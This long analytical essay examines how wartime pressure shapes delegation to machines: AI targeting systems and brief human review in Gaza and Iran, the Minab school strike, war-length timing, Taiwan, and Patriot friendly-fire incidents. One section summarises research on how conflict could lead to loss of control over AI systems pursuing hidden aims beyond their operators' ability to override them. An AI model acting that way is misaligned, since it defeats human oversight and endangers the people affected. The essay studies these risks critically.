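Scaling up new systems has been slower than inventing them. The Ukrainian company ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its guidance kit to each new drone model, and Ukraine has hundreds of drone makers. Molloy thinks the industry must standardise to avoid an uncoordinated "zoo of drones", and finds that it has begun to. When Ukraine ordered more than 200 long-range reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, the company could build only 120 a year.

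Russia has been better at spreading innovations across its forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually invents first, and Russia then copies the result and adopts it widely. CSIS estimates that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encrypted guidance software takes much longer to reproduce. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 with new methods and elite drone units but did not break through decisively, because Ukraine kept adapting too.

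## How wartime tempo shortened human review of AI-generated targets

In Ukraine, machines have mostly taken over the last seconds of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. The Israeli army in Gaza and American forces in Iran used software at a much earlier stage, to propose targets for officers to approve. Neither force formally gave up the decision to strike. But the software could propose targets much faster than people could check them, and people involved in both wars have described checks that were very short or that commanders overrode.

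### From sensor to strike

The best documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or corrects the label, and officers decide whether the object is a lawful target and how urgent it is. The software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, using time, distance and fuel, and a user orders the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, analysts study the damage and draw up the next list of targets.

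Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026).

A correctly labelled building can still be the wrong target. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a building hasn't confirmed who uses the building, and the record of its users may be years old. The labels can also be wrong. In American tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. CSIS reports that the system has improved a great deal since then.

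Maven's supporters have a good argument that it could improve review. Officers told the Wall Street Journal that analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence American forces typically collect, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. The rest may include evidence of civilians, such as a picture of a playground. Software that gathers the evidence could give people more time to think about it, as long as their commander doesn't use the time saved to attack more targets.

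### Minutes per target

The time available for each target is

review time per target = reviewers × working minutes ÷ targets

If a headquarters handles 1,000 targets a day and each reviewer works a 12-hour shift, 20 reviewers can give each target 14.4 minutes of one person's time. A staff of 2,000 could give each target 24 person-hours, enough for 24 people to spend an hour each on it.

These figures are illustrative. The real number of reviewers in Gaza and Iran is not public, and the calculation assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that nobody looked at the targets earlier. It does show that review gets shorter when the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers, and that faster software alone doesn't change the length of review.

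### The claim that 20 people replaced 2,000

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff and that many people consider the most efficient in American history. This comparison has become a popular claim about Maven.

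The study therefore compared exercises with a war. Some of the exercises ended with live fire, but at uninhabited practice targets. Probasco left out details of how the system works because it was in use, and does not give the performance measure behind the comparison. The general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison does not show that 20 people could check targets as carefully as the larger staff had.

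Some later accounts left out these limits. The Decoder wrote in a heading that 20 people "replace" 2,000, although its text mentions the exercises. Tech Brew described the 2,000 staff as intelligence analysts and applied the comparison to the war in Iran, which began 18 months after Probasco published the study.

Most of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell were probably not reviewing targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Sixty people could spend 43 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, so the fall to 14.4 minutes would be threefold instead of a hundredfold. Cukor's percentages sound like a figure of speech, and he was defending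 his own project, but a hundredfold is certainly too high an estimate.

Army leaders hoped to make decisions much faster. Probasco describes a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets that officers choose and those they dismiss. If twenty people divided the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel began its war in Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army used several targeting systems. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other facilities to bomb, while Lavender marked people as suspected militants. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

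Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from one investigation, Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI raised output from about 50 targets a year to about 100 a day | A former Israeli chief of staff, by name |
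| Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | Anonymous officers |
| Officers could adopt its lists without checking the reasons for each name | Anonymous officers |
| A check took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer |
| About 10 per cent of the names were errors | Anonymous officers, citing an internal sample |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Anonymous officers |
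| A strike on a senior commander could kill more than 100 | Anonymous officers |

The figures for target output exaggerate what the software did, because the chief of staff was comparing an 11-day operation in 2021, when the army was looking hard for targets, with years when there was little fighting. By his account, Israel could already produce targets at this rate more than two years before the war in which it reportedly shortened its checks.

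Longreads (2024) and many others highlighted the 20-second check. According to the officer, it was meant to confirm that the person on the list was a man. The militant groups' armed wings had no women, so a woman's name was an obvious mistake. The check could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

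At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 17 shifts of 12 hours. Twenty officers working the same shifts could have spent 14.4 minutes on each name and finished in 37 days. The war lasted two years, and Israel called up some 300,000 reservists at the start. Few of them were trained intelligence analysts, but it is hard to believe the army couldn't find 20 more.

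The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It called information systems "merely tools for analysts" (quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026) and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Such a rule could have existed even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each examination. But the anonymous officers said that in the first weeks there was no requirement to examine the evidence at all, which directly contradicts the military's statement. The testimony of six people with first-hand knowledge is strong evidence that some units worked this way, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

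An earlier investigation by the same magazine described similar conditions around the Gospel. One former intelligence officer told the magazine that the system served a "mass assassination factory" (Longreads, 2023). Another officer said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look into a target deeply, and knew that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. That measure has the same fault as the body count in Vietnam, since an officer who rejects a doubtful target lowers his own score.

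### The first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. At that average of about 340 a day, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have had about 42 minutes per target.

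Experts cited by RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) say the first day was roughly twice the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The two figures can't both refer to strikes per day, since about 500 were evidently possible in 2003. The tenfold figure may refer to how fast staff could process targets. An official quoted by CSIS said that speed had also risen tenfold with image recognition.

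Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or even days. He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. But an officer can make a final decision in seconds, and Cooper did not say how long his officers took. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

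Reviewers could have checked some of the first day's 1,000 targets before that day. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years. In the weeks before the attack, they added hundreds of new locations to the lists, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays the Washington Post. If 20 reviewers had spent a month on 1,000 targets, they could have given each one more than seven hours. Reviewers had to work through old files as well as new ones, but the United States and Israel set the deadline for this work by choosing when to start the war.

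### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

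The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances had since separated the school from the base, and that satellite pictures showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Some American analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody corrected the military's main targeting database. Central Command then created the strike coordinates from outdated information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

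Officials at first played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Central Command would not comment on whether AI had played a part because the investigation was still open, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Critics worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without looking further.

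By autumn the critics had more evidence. People involved in the internal inquiry told Bloomberg, whose findings EconoTimes and Chennamkulath both summarise, that Maven had included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists had taken minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then.

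The two explanations overlap a good deal. People failed to update the record, the software passed on the outdated record as a recommendation, and other people approved it. A military can also make this kind of mistake slowly and without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still showed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have led people to act faster on an error that was already in the files, and to trust it too much.

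The best evidence that wartime tempo mattered is Cohen's report, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed alerts in the targeting database. The alerts warned that some of the database's information was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to Harici, a senior officer had to approve each target added to a strike list, so the people with the power to refuse a target had the information they needed available and decided not to stop.

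More time for review would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture. A few minutes might have been enough if that picture had been on the screen.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The wider Pentagon programme had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) found that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the rank at which officers could authorise lethal force. Officials did not make these decisions under the time pressure of an opening attack.

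Central Command also limited what the rest of the force could learn from Minab. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third and most thorough stage. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced it. Cohen's sources said that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to interviews with people involved in the strike, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

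One strike on a school does not settle whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate overall. A system that combines more evidence could prevent mistakes that nobody hears about. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### What made the checks so short

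The enemy's speed, the cause given in the AI risk argument, does limit the time for human review of some targets. An Iranian missile launcher can fire and drive away, so an officer who spends an hour reviewing it may lose it and face another launch. Klare notes that officials also valued speed because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. But a naval base and the school next to it don't move. Even in Gaza, where the targets were people, the system called Where's Daddy? reportedly waited for men to come home, and an army that can wait hours or days for that can use the time to check who they are.

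Political and command pressure for more strikes explains more of the shortened review. Abraham's sources said their superiors kept demanding new targets after the army had used up its existing ones. Cohen's sources described a similar rush in Iran. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo increased the pressure on commanders to create targets quickly. This pressure is hard to separate from military need, because a government that wants a short war has military reasons for a heavy first blow. Israel's leaders also faced a public that had just suffered the deadliest day in the country's history.

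The software then let the army meet the demand. Without the Gospel, an Israeli commander who wanted 100 new targets a day would have had to wait for analysts to find them, and the delay would have limited how much the army bombed. But a long list doesn't force anyone to approve it quickly. Commanders can add reviewers, leave most of the list untouched, or let people approve targets faster. Their choice depends on the rules and on how badly they want the strikes.

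In Gaza, looser targeting rules may have created the need for automated target selection. Abraham's sources said that the army had previously bombed private homes only when targeting senior militants, who were few enough for officers to investigate individually. After 7 October it extended the practice to members of the armed wings of any rank. That produced a list of tens of thousands, which analysts could not have compiled by hand in a few weeks. Higher limits on civilian deaths then removed another reason to pause over a strike. According to Common Dreams, one source told the magazine's earlier investigation that the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, also stresses that the Gospel operated alongside looser rules on what to bomb and how many civilians to risk.

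| Possible cause | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy speed | Weak, since the army could often wait | Strong for mobile launchers, weak for buildings |
| Demand for strikes | Strong, according to anonymous officers | Strong on the first day, according to anonymous officials |
| Supply of targets from software | Necessary for a list this long | Important, but older lists also supplied targets |
| Chosen rules | Strong, and loosened after the war began | Strong, and partly loosened in 2025 |

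The ratings are rough and depend heavily on anonymous sources who may have wanted to blame their superiors. But in both wars, the shortest checks seem to have resulted more from the attackers' own decisions than from anything the enemy did.

### Whether rivalry explains Gaza

Hamas had no system comparable to Lavender. If Israeli officers had spent 15 minutes reviewing each name, Hamas would not have used the delay to generate its own targets with faster software. The spiral of faster machines and faster fighting that Hendrycks et al. describe could not have started in Gaza.

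Rivalry may still explain why Israel had the software. Israel also faced Hezbollah and Iran, both much stronger militarily than Hamas, and probably wanted a way to find targets quickly in a war with either. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name. In the passage that Progressive Hub reproduces, he called for machines to remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. He was therefore arguing for less human review two years before the war gave the army a reason to apply that idea to tens of thousands of people.

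Any enemy creates pressure to delegate, whether or not it has AI, and a defender of the rivalry argument could point to this. Hamas fighters who survived could ambush Israeli soldiers, so slow approval was a military disadvantage. But the resulting pressure has to be strong enough to explain a 20-second check. If 20 officers could have reviewed the whole list properly in 37 days, skipping the work would have gained Israel only a few weeks in a war that lasted two years.

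The war in Gaza therefore supports the view that forces delegate more in war, but it weakens the usual explanation for why they do. It also shows a limit to what an arms control agreement could achieve. Two rivals might each agree to keep careful human review if the other did the same, but Hamas had no AI targeting software to give up, so Israel would have needed its own reasons for restraint.

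## How the expected length of a war changes the timing

The United States and Israel already had their targeting software when they attacked Iran, whereas Ukraine developed most of its drone guidance while fighting. A force that expects to win or lose within weeks has to build its machines and decide who may use them beforehand, because almost nothing it starts during the war will be ready in time. A force that expects years of fighting can postpone many of those decisions, but it may also turn to machines because it can't replace the people it loses.

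### How much of a war a force fights without the answer

Suppose a force goes to war without a capability it needs, and discovers this on the first day. The part of the war it fights without the capability is

share = smaller of (adaptation time, length of war) ÷ length of war

If the force takes six months to adapt, it fights all of a six-week war without the capability, but only an eighth of a four-year war.

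| Adaptation time | Six-week war | One-year war | Four-year war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Six months | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Two years | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The share measures how much of the war is left once the force has adapted, not how much the force loses in total. The six-week war ends before a force that needs six months can adapt, so none of it is left. At a steady rate of loss, though, the same force loses about four times as much before it adapts in the four-year war as it loses in the whole six-week war.

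The calculation also assumes that losses are spread evenly over the war, which is often wrong. Suppose half the losses in a four-year war fall in the first month and the rest are spread evenly over the other 47. A force that adapts in six months then suffers 55 per cent of its losses before it has the capability, instead of 12.5 per cent. If the opening attack ends the war, the force suffers all its losses without the capability, however long a war it had planned for. France and Britain planned in 1939 to outlast Germany over several years, but France collapsed within six weeks of the German attack in 1940.

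In the war with Iran, the American-led coalition fired munitions fastest at the start. It fired about 5,200 in the first four days, according to *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), and 11,294 by day 16, according to RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*. A weapon that arrived on the fifth day would have missed a quarter of those 16 days but about 46 per cent of the firing.

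Permission to use a machine can change much faster than the machine itself, because a minister can sign an order in an afternoon. A force needs permission in advance only if an attack could be over before anyone could give the order.

A long war gives a force time to learn, but it also uses up trained people. Suppose an army starts with 1,000 drone pilots, loses 5 per cent of them each month and trains 30 replacements a month. It has about 970 pilots after six weeks, a shortage it would hardly notice, and about 720 after two years. By then it has a strong reason to let software do part of a pilot's work.

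Software may also be the easiest thing to change. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, from the American think tank SCSP, argues that software upgrades avoid many of the physical limits on adaptation, while most Western economies can't quickly replace lost ships, aircraft and munitions. A force short of pilots and missiles might therefore find it easier to change what its drones can do than to get more of either. This is plausible, though a shortage doesn't guarantee it. Vision of Humanity describes Ukraine arming cheap drones to offset its smaller number of soldiers, but for years people still piloted nearly all of them.

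### Planning for one length and getting another

The armies of Europe planned for quick campaigns in 1914, but the war lasted more than four years. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, finds that senior officers in all the main countries knew a long war was possible, and that German planners thought it perhaps likely. The Germans planned a fast campaign because they expected their enemies, who had more people and money, to win a long war. Morgan-Owen rejects the familiar explanation, which CSBA's *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I* repeats, that leaders shared a mistaken belief that a war between great powers would be brief.

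Some German and British decisions suggest that not everyone expected the war to end by Christmas 1914. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, left the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could keep importing goods through it in a long war. In August 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed building new destroyers and submarines, and the ships that the Admiralty ordered could not enter service before the middle of 1915. Britain also began raising a mass army that would not be ready until well into 1915, and hardly any politicians objected.

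A government can therefore prepare for a different war from the one it expects. Germany prepared for a short war because it feared a long one. A state that fears a long war feels more pressure to have everything ready in peacetime than a state that is confident it could survive a slow start, even if both expect a war of the same length.

People who expected a long war still did not know what equipment it would require. Britain first used tanks in large numbers in November 1917, about three-quarters of the way through the war. If the fighting had ended by Christmas 1914, the committee that developed the tank would probably never have met.

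### A short campaign in a longer war

Early in March 2026, President Trump said the initial projection for the war with Iran had been four to five weeks, according to PolitiFact. *Pentagon sees Iran war lasting up to six weeks, Trump aide says* (Judson, 2026) reported a Pentagon estimate of four to six weeks. The main air campaign lasted 39 days by the count in Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026), within the Pentagon's estimate, but the war continued. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but fighting escalated again in July, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). In early December they were still exchanging strikes, at a lower intensity, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported.

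American forces fought those 39 days mostly with systems they already had, including Maven, which grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, was first used in combat on the opening day of the war, according to EurAsian Times (2026).

They lacked a cheap way to shoot down Shaheds. The Cipher Brief reported that Ukraine had offered its technology for this almost seven months earlier and the Trump administration had turned it down. An Iranian drone strike then killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Boot writes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles in 16 days. A Patriot costs about $3.4 million and a Shahed about $35,000.

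AP's *Tracing the US military's learning curve on fighting Iran's drones* (2026) describes how, within two weeks, the Americans were bringing in Merops, a system that flies drones against drones and uses AI to navigate through jamming. They could move that quickly because others had already tested Merops in combat in Ukraine. Two weeks was only 36 per cent of the campaign, but Iran was launching 83 per cent fewer drones in the second week than at the start, so even a defence that worked everywhere from day 14 would probably have come too late for most of the drones.

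Tactics can change faster than equipment. Israel and Iran fought for only 12 days in June 2025, but JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) found that Iran adapted its attacks well enough to get through some air defences.

The model leaves out the American advantage of choosing when to attack. The United States could have waited until its drone defences were ready. A country that expects to be attacked can't do that and has to prepare for a short war even if it hopes for a long one.

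### Taiwan

Much of the current argument about how long a major war would last concerns Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. *The Short-War Illusion* (Curlee, 2026) explains that an invasion would be a race. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the mainland at the strait's narrowest point, and most American forces would need weeks or months to reach it. China's most attractive plan is therefore to kill or capture Taiwan's leaders and seize the capital before those forces arrive. Under this plan, China's army, which has no recent experience of war, would have very little time to learn during the fighting.

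American planning has tended to mirror the Chinese plan. Montgomery and Ouellet (2024), in *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War*, argue that the Pentagon has concentrated on tools to stop an invasion fleet during the crossing and seems committed to a decisive battle. According to Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario*, planners who rely on this one scenario come to picture war with China as short and decisive. Some short conflicts are plausible, though. The German Marshall Fund (2026), for example, asked its experts to assess a limited clash around Taiwan lasting several weeks.

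Many analysts now expect a much longer war. Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, describes growing discussion of a long war between the United States and China, and quotes the analyst Iskander Rehman, who thinks it would most likely become a war of attrition across several regions. The Strategist's *The protraction trap* (2026) argues that such a war would be hard to end because governments would stake their legitimacy on it, allies would complicate any settlement, the fighting could reach a stalemate, and nuclear weapons would limit how far either side could escalate to break it. Curlee cites the historian Cathal Nolan, who surveyed six centuries of great-power wars and found that states repeatedly bet on a quick victory and got a long war.

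The historical evidence favours the long-war analysts, though the Atlantic Council accepts that Taiwan could be an exception while calling it irresponsible to plan on that. The two sides are partly discussing different wars, because the United States and China could fight for years after Taiwan itself had fallen or run out of fuel. Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and keeps only days of liquefied natural gas in reserve. A blockade could stop almost anything from reaching it, whereas Ukraine has received equipment across its land borders throughout its war. The adaptation time for any machine that Taiwan has to import could therefore be longer than the war, even if the war lasted several years.

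Taiwan therefore has strong reasons to build its machines and decide what they are allowed to do now. China would probably cut undersea cables and attack command posts at the start of a war, and Taiwan could not count on having two years to develop a response, as Ukraine had with jamming. Curlee recommends authorizing officers in advance to fight on if the country's leaders are dead or out of contact. This recommendation is about people, but the same reasoning applies to a drone that may lose contact with its operator.

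Speed alone is a weaker reason to let machines choose targets in the strait. A landing ship traveling at 15 knots would take nearly six hours to cross 100 miles, which leaves time for a person to approve an attack on it. Approving attacks would be difficult because of the number of ships and the broken links to the people who must give approval.

Ammunition shortages are part of the case for the United States to prepare early. Boot reports warnings that it could run out of key munitions within a week of war with China, and the war with Iran used up the US Army's entire stock of one new missile. If the war continued after such a shortage, American forces would depend more on cheap weapons that factories could make in quantity. Many of those would be drones that need pilots, so planners who take the possibility of a long war seriously have a reason to develop autonomy before it starts, and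 could expect more pressure to use it as the war went on.

### Ships that defend themselves

Navies delegated one kind of decision to fire to machines long before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and mostly in peacetime. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced around 1980 to shoot down missiles close to a ship. Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Phalanx, Aegis and the Army's Patriot can all select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

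The reason is flight time. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* covers a version of the system that, in automatic control, ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers those distances in 30 and 12 seconds. A supersonic missile at 700 metres a second takes 13 and 5. A 20-second check, which one officer reported for names on Lavender's list, would use up two-thirds of the longest of those times and exceed the other three. According to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*, a Phalanx in the Red Sea destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have been about five seconds from the ship.

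An attack like this resembles a very short war because it leaves no time to adapt. It lasts half a minute, while developing the gun takes years, so the navy has to have the gun installed and authorized to fire beforehand. Earlier combat had helped to identify the danger, since Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles in 1967. But the US Navy did not wait to lose its own ships to missiles before it developed Phalanx.

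Automatic ship defence therefore shows that pressure to delegate does not come *only* in war. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the pressure comes *mainly* in war, because the task is unusual. Hardly anything except a missile flies at a warship that low and fast, and nobody is on board. The Navy can also test the gun in peacetime by firing at target drones. Small boats can threaten a ship too, and became a much greater concern after suicide bombers used one to attack USS *Cole* in 2000, but a boat is slower than a missile and may belong to a fisherman. Phalanx engages surface targets under manual control, as Naval Gazing (2021) explains. The latest version adds a camera and an automatic tracker, but an operator still fires.

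The exception covers a narrow kind of task, but dozens of countries have automatic defences of some sort. It could also grow, because faster missiles leave less time to respond and a large enough swarm of slow drones could overwhelm an operator who has to approve each shot. In the first 16 days of the war with Iran, coalition forces fired about 509,500 rounds from C-RAM (a land version of Phalanx) and similar guns, according to RUSI figures in Hvylya's *Half a Million Rounds for $25 Million*. That total does not measure how often a person approved the firing, but it shows how heavily a modern force can depend on such guns from the first day of a war.

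Having the gun did not guarantee that a crew would use it. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States was not at war with Iraq. The ship had a working Phalanx, but the crew did not activate it before the missiles struck, and 37 sailors died. Military Machine reports that the Navy then required ships to keep Phalanx in automatic mode in combat zones. The Navy had bought the gun in peacetime but made this rule only after a deadly attack.

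## Whether war makes forces accept unreliable machines or take control back

War can lead armed forces to give machines more control or to take it back, depending on what kind of mistake a machine makes and who suffers from it. The US Navy responded to the attack on the *Stark* by allowing a machine to fire in more situations. In Iraq in 2003, American commanders withdrew another machine's permission to fire after it helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in under two weeks.

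### How conflict could weaken control of AI

Kempkey and colleagues argue that war may make loss of control more likely. They define loss of control as AI systems acting largely by themselves, towards aims their operators can't reliably predict, limit or override. They consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers, and describe three ways these conflicts could raise that risk.

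One risk is that a government rushes an AI system into use before anyone has established that it does what its designers intended. Another is that a government using AI to replace worn-down staff lets it see secret data, issue orders or act without approval. If the system has hidden aims, it can then do more to pursue them.

War may also make failures harder to detect and correct. Outsiders may not know what is happening in a war zone, may be unable to trace a disaster to an AI system, or may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down. AI systems from different sides may interact and fail in ways that none would alone.

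The paper gives good objections to each of these arguments. Armed forces may still prefer predictable equipment, safety measures may reduce speed or capability only slightly, and ordinary competition over AI may create as much pressure as a war does. AI could help a weak government keep better records and supervise more, as long as people can still override it. Satellite pictures may also make war zones easier to observe.

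Kempkey and her co-authors call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and do not assign it a probability. It also depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining AI systems capable enough to escape control. The recent incidents the paper cites come from the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI, not from a battlefield. But armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, and that history offers some evidence on whether failures in war make commanders more cautious.

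### Patriot before 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace, and the Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode.

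In the Gulf War of 1991, crews needed automatic mode to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles in time. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army came out of the war confident. It then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley says he wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this reliance on automatic mode, and that a specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him he had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

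### Two friendly aircraft

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, three days after the invasion of Iraq began, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF system had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning.

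The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence and had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

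The inquiry also found faults outside the crew's control. The software's criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat, but they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause.

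Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

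The crew had fired at the Tornado themselves after the machine misidentified it. The machine fired at the F/A-18 after an officer set it off without realising that he was authorising a shot.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in the campaign.

### Why such a rare error mattered

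A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably stopped them all. But it operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended more operator control. It also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft (identification friend or foe, or IFF) had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

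Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot fired at two of them by mistake. That is one error per 20,500 sorties, which sounds very reliable. But there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, so

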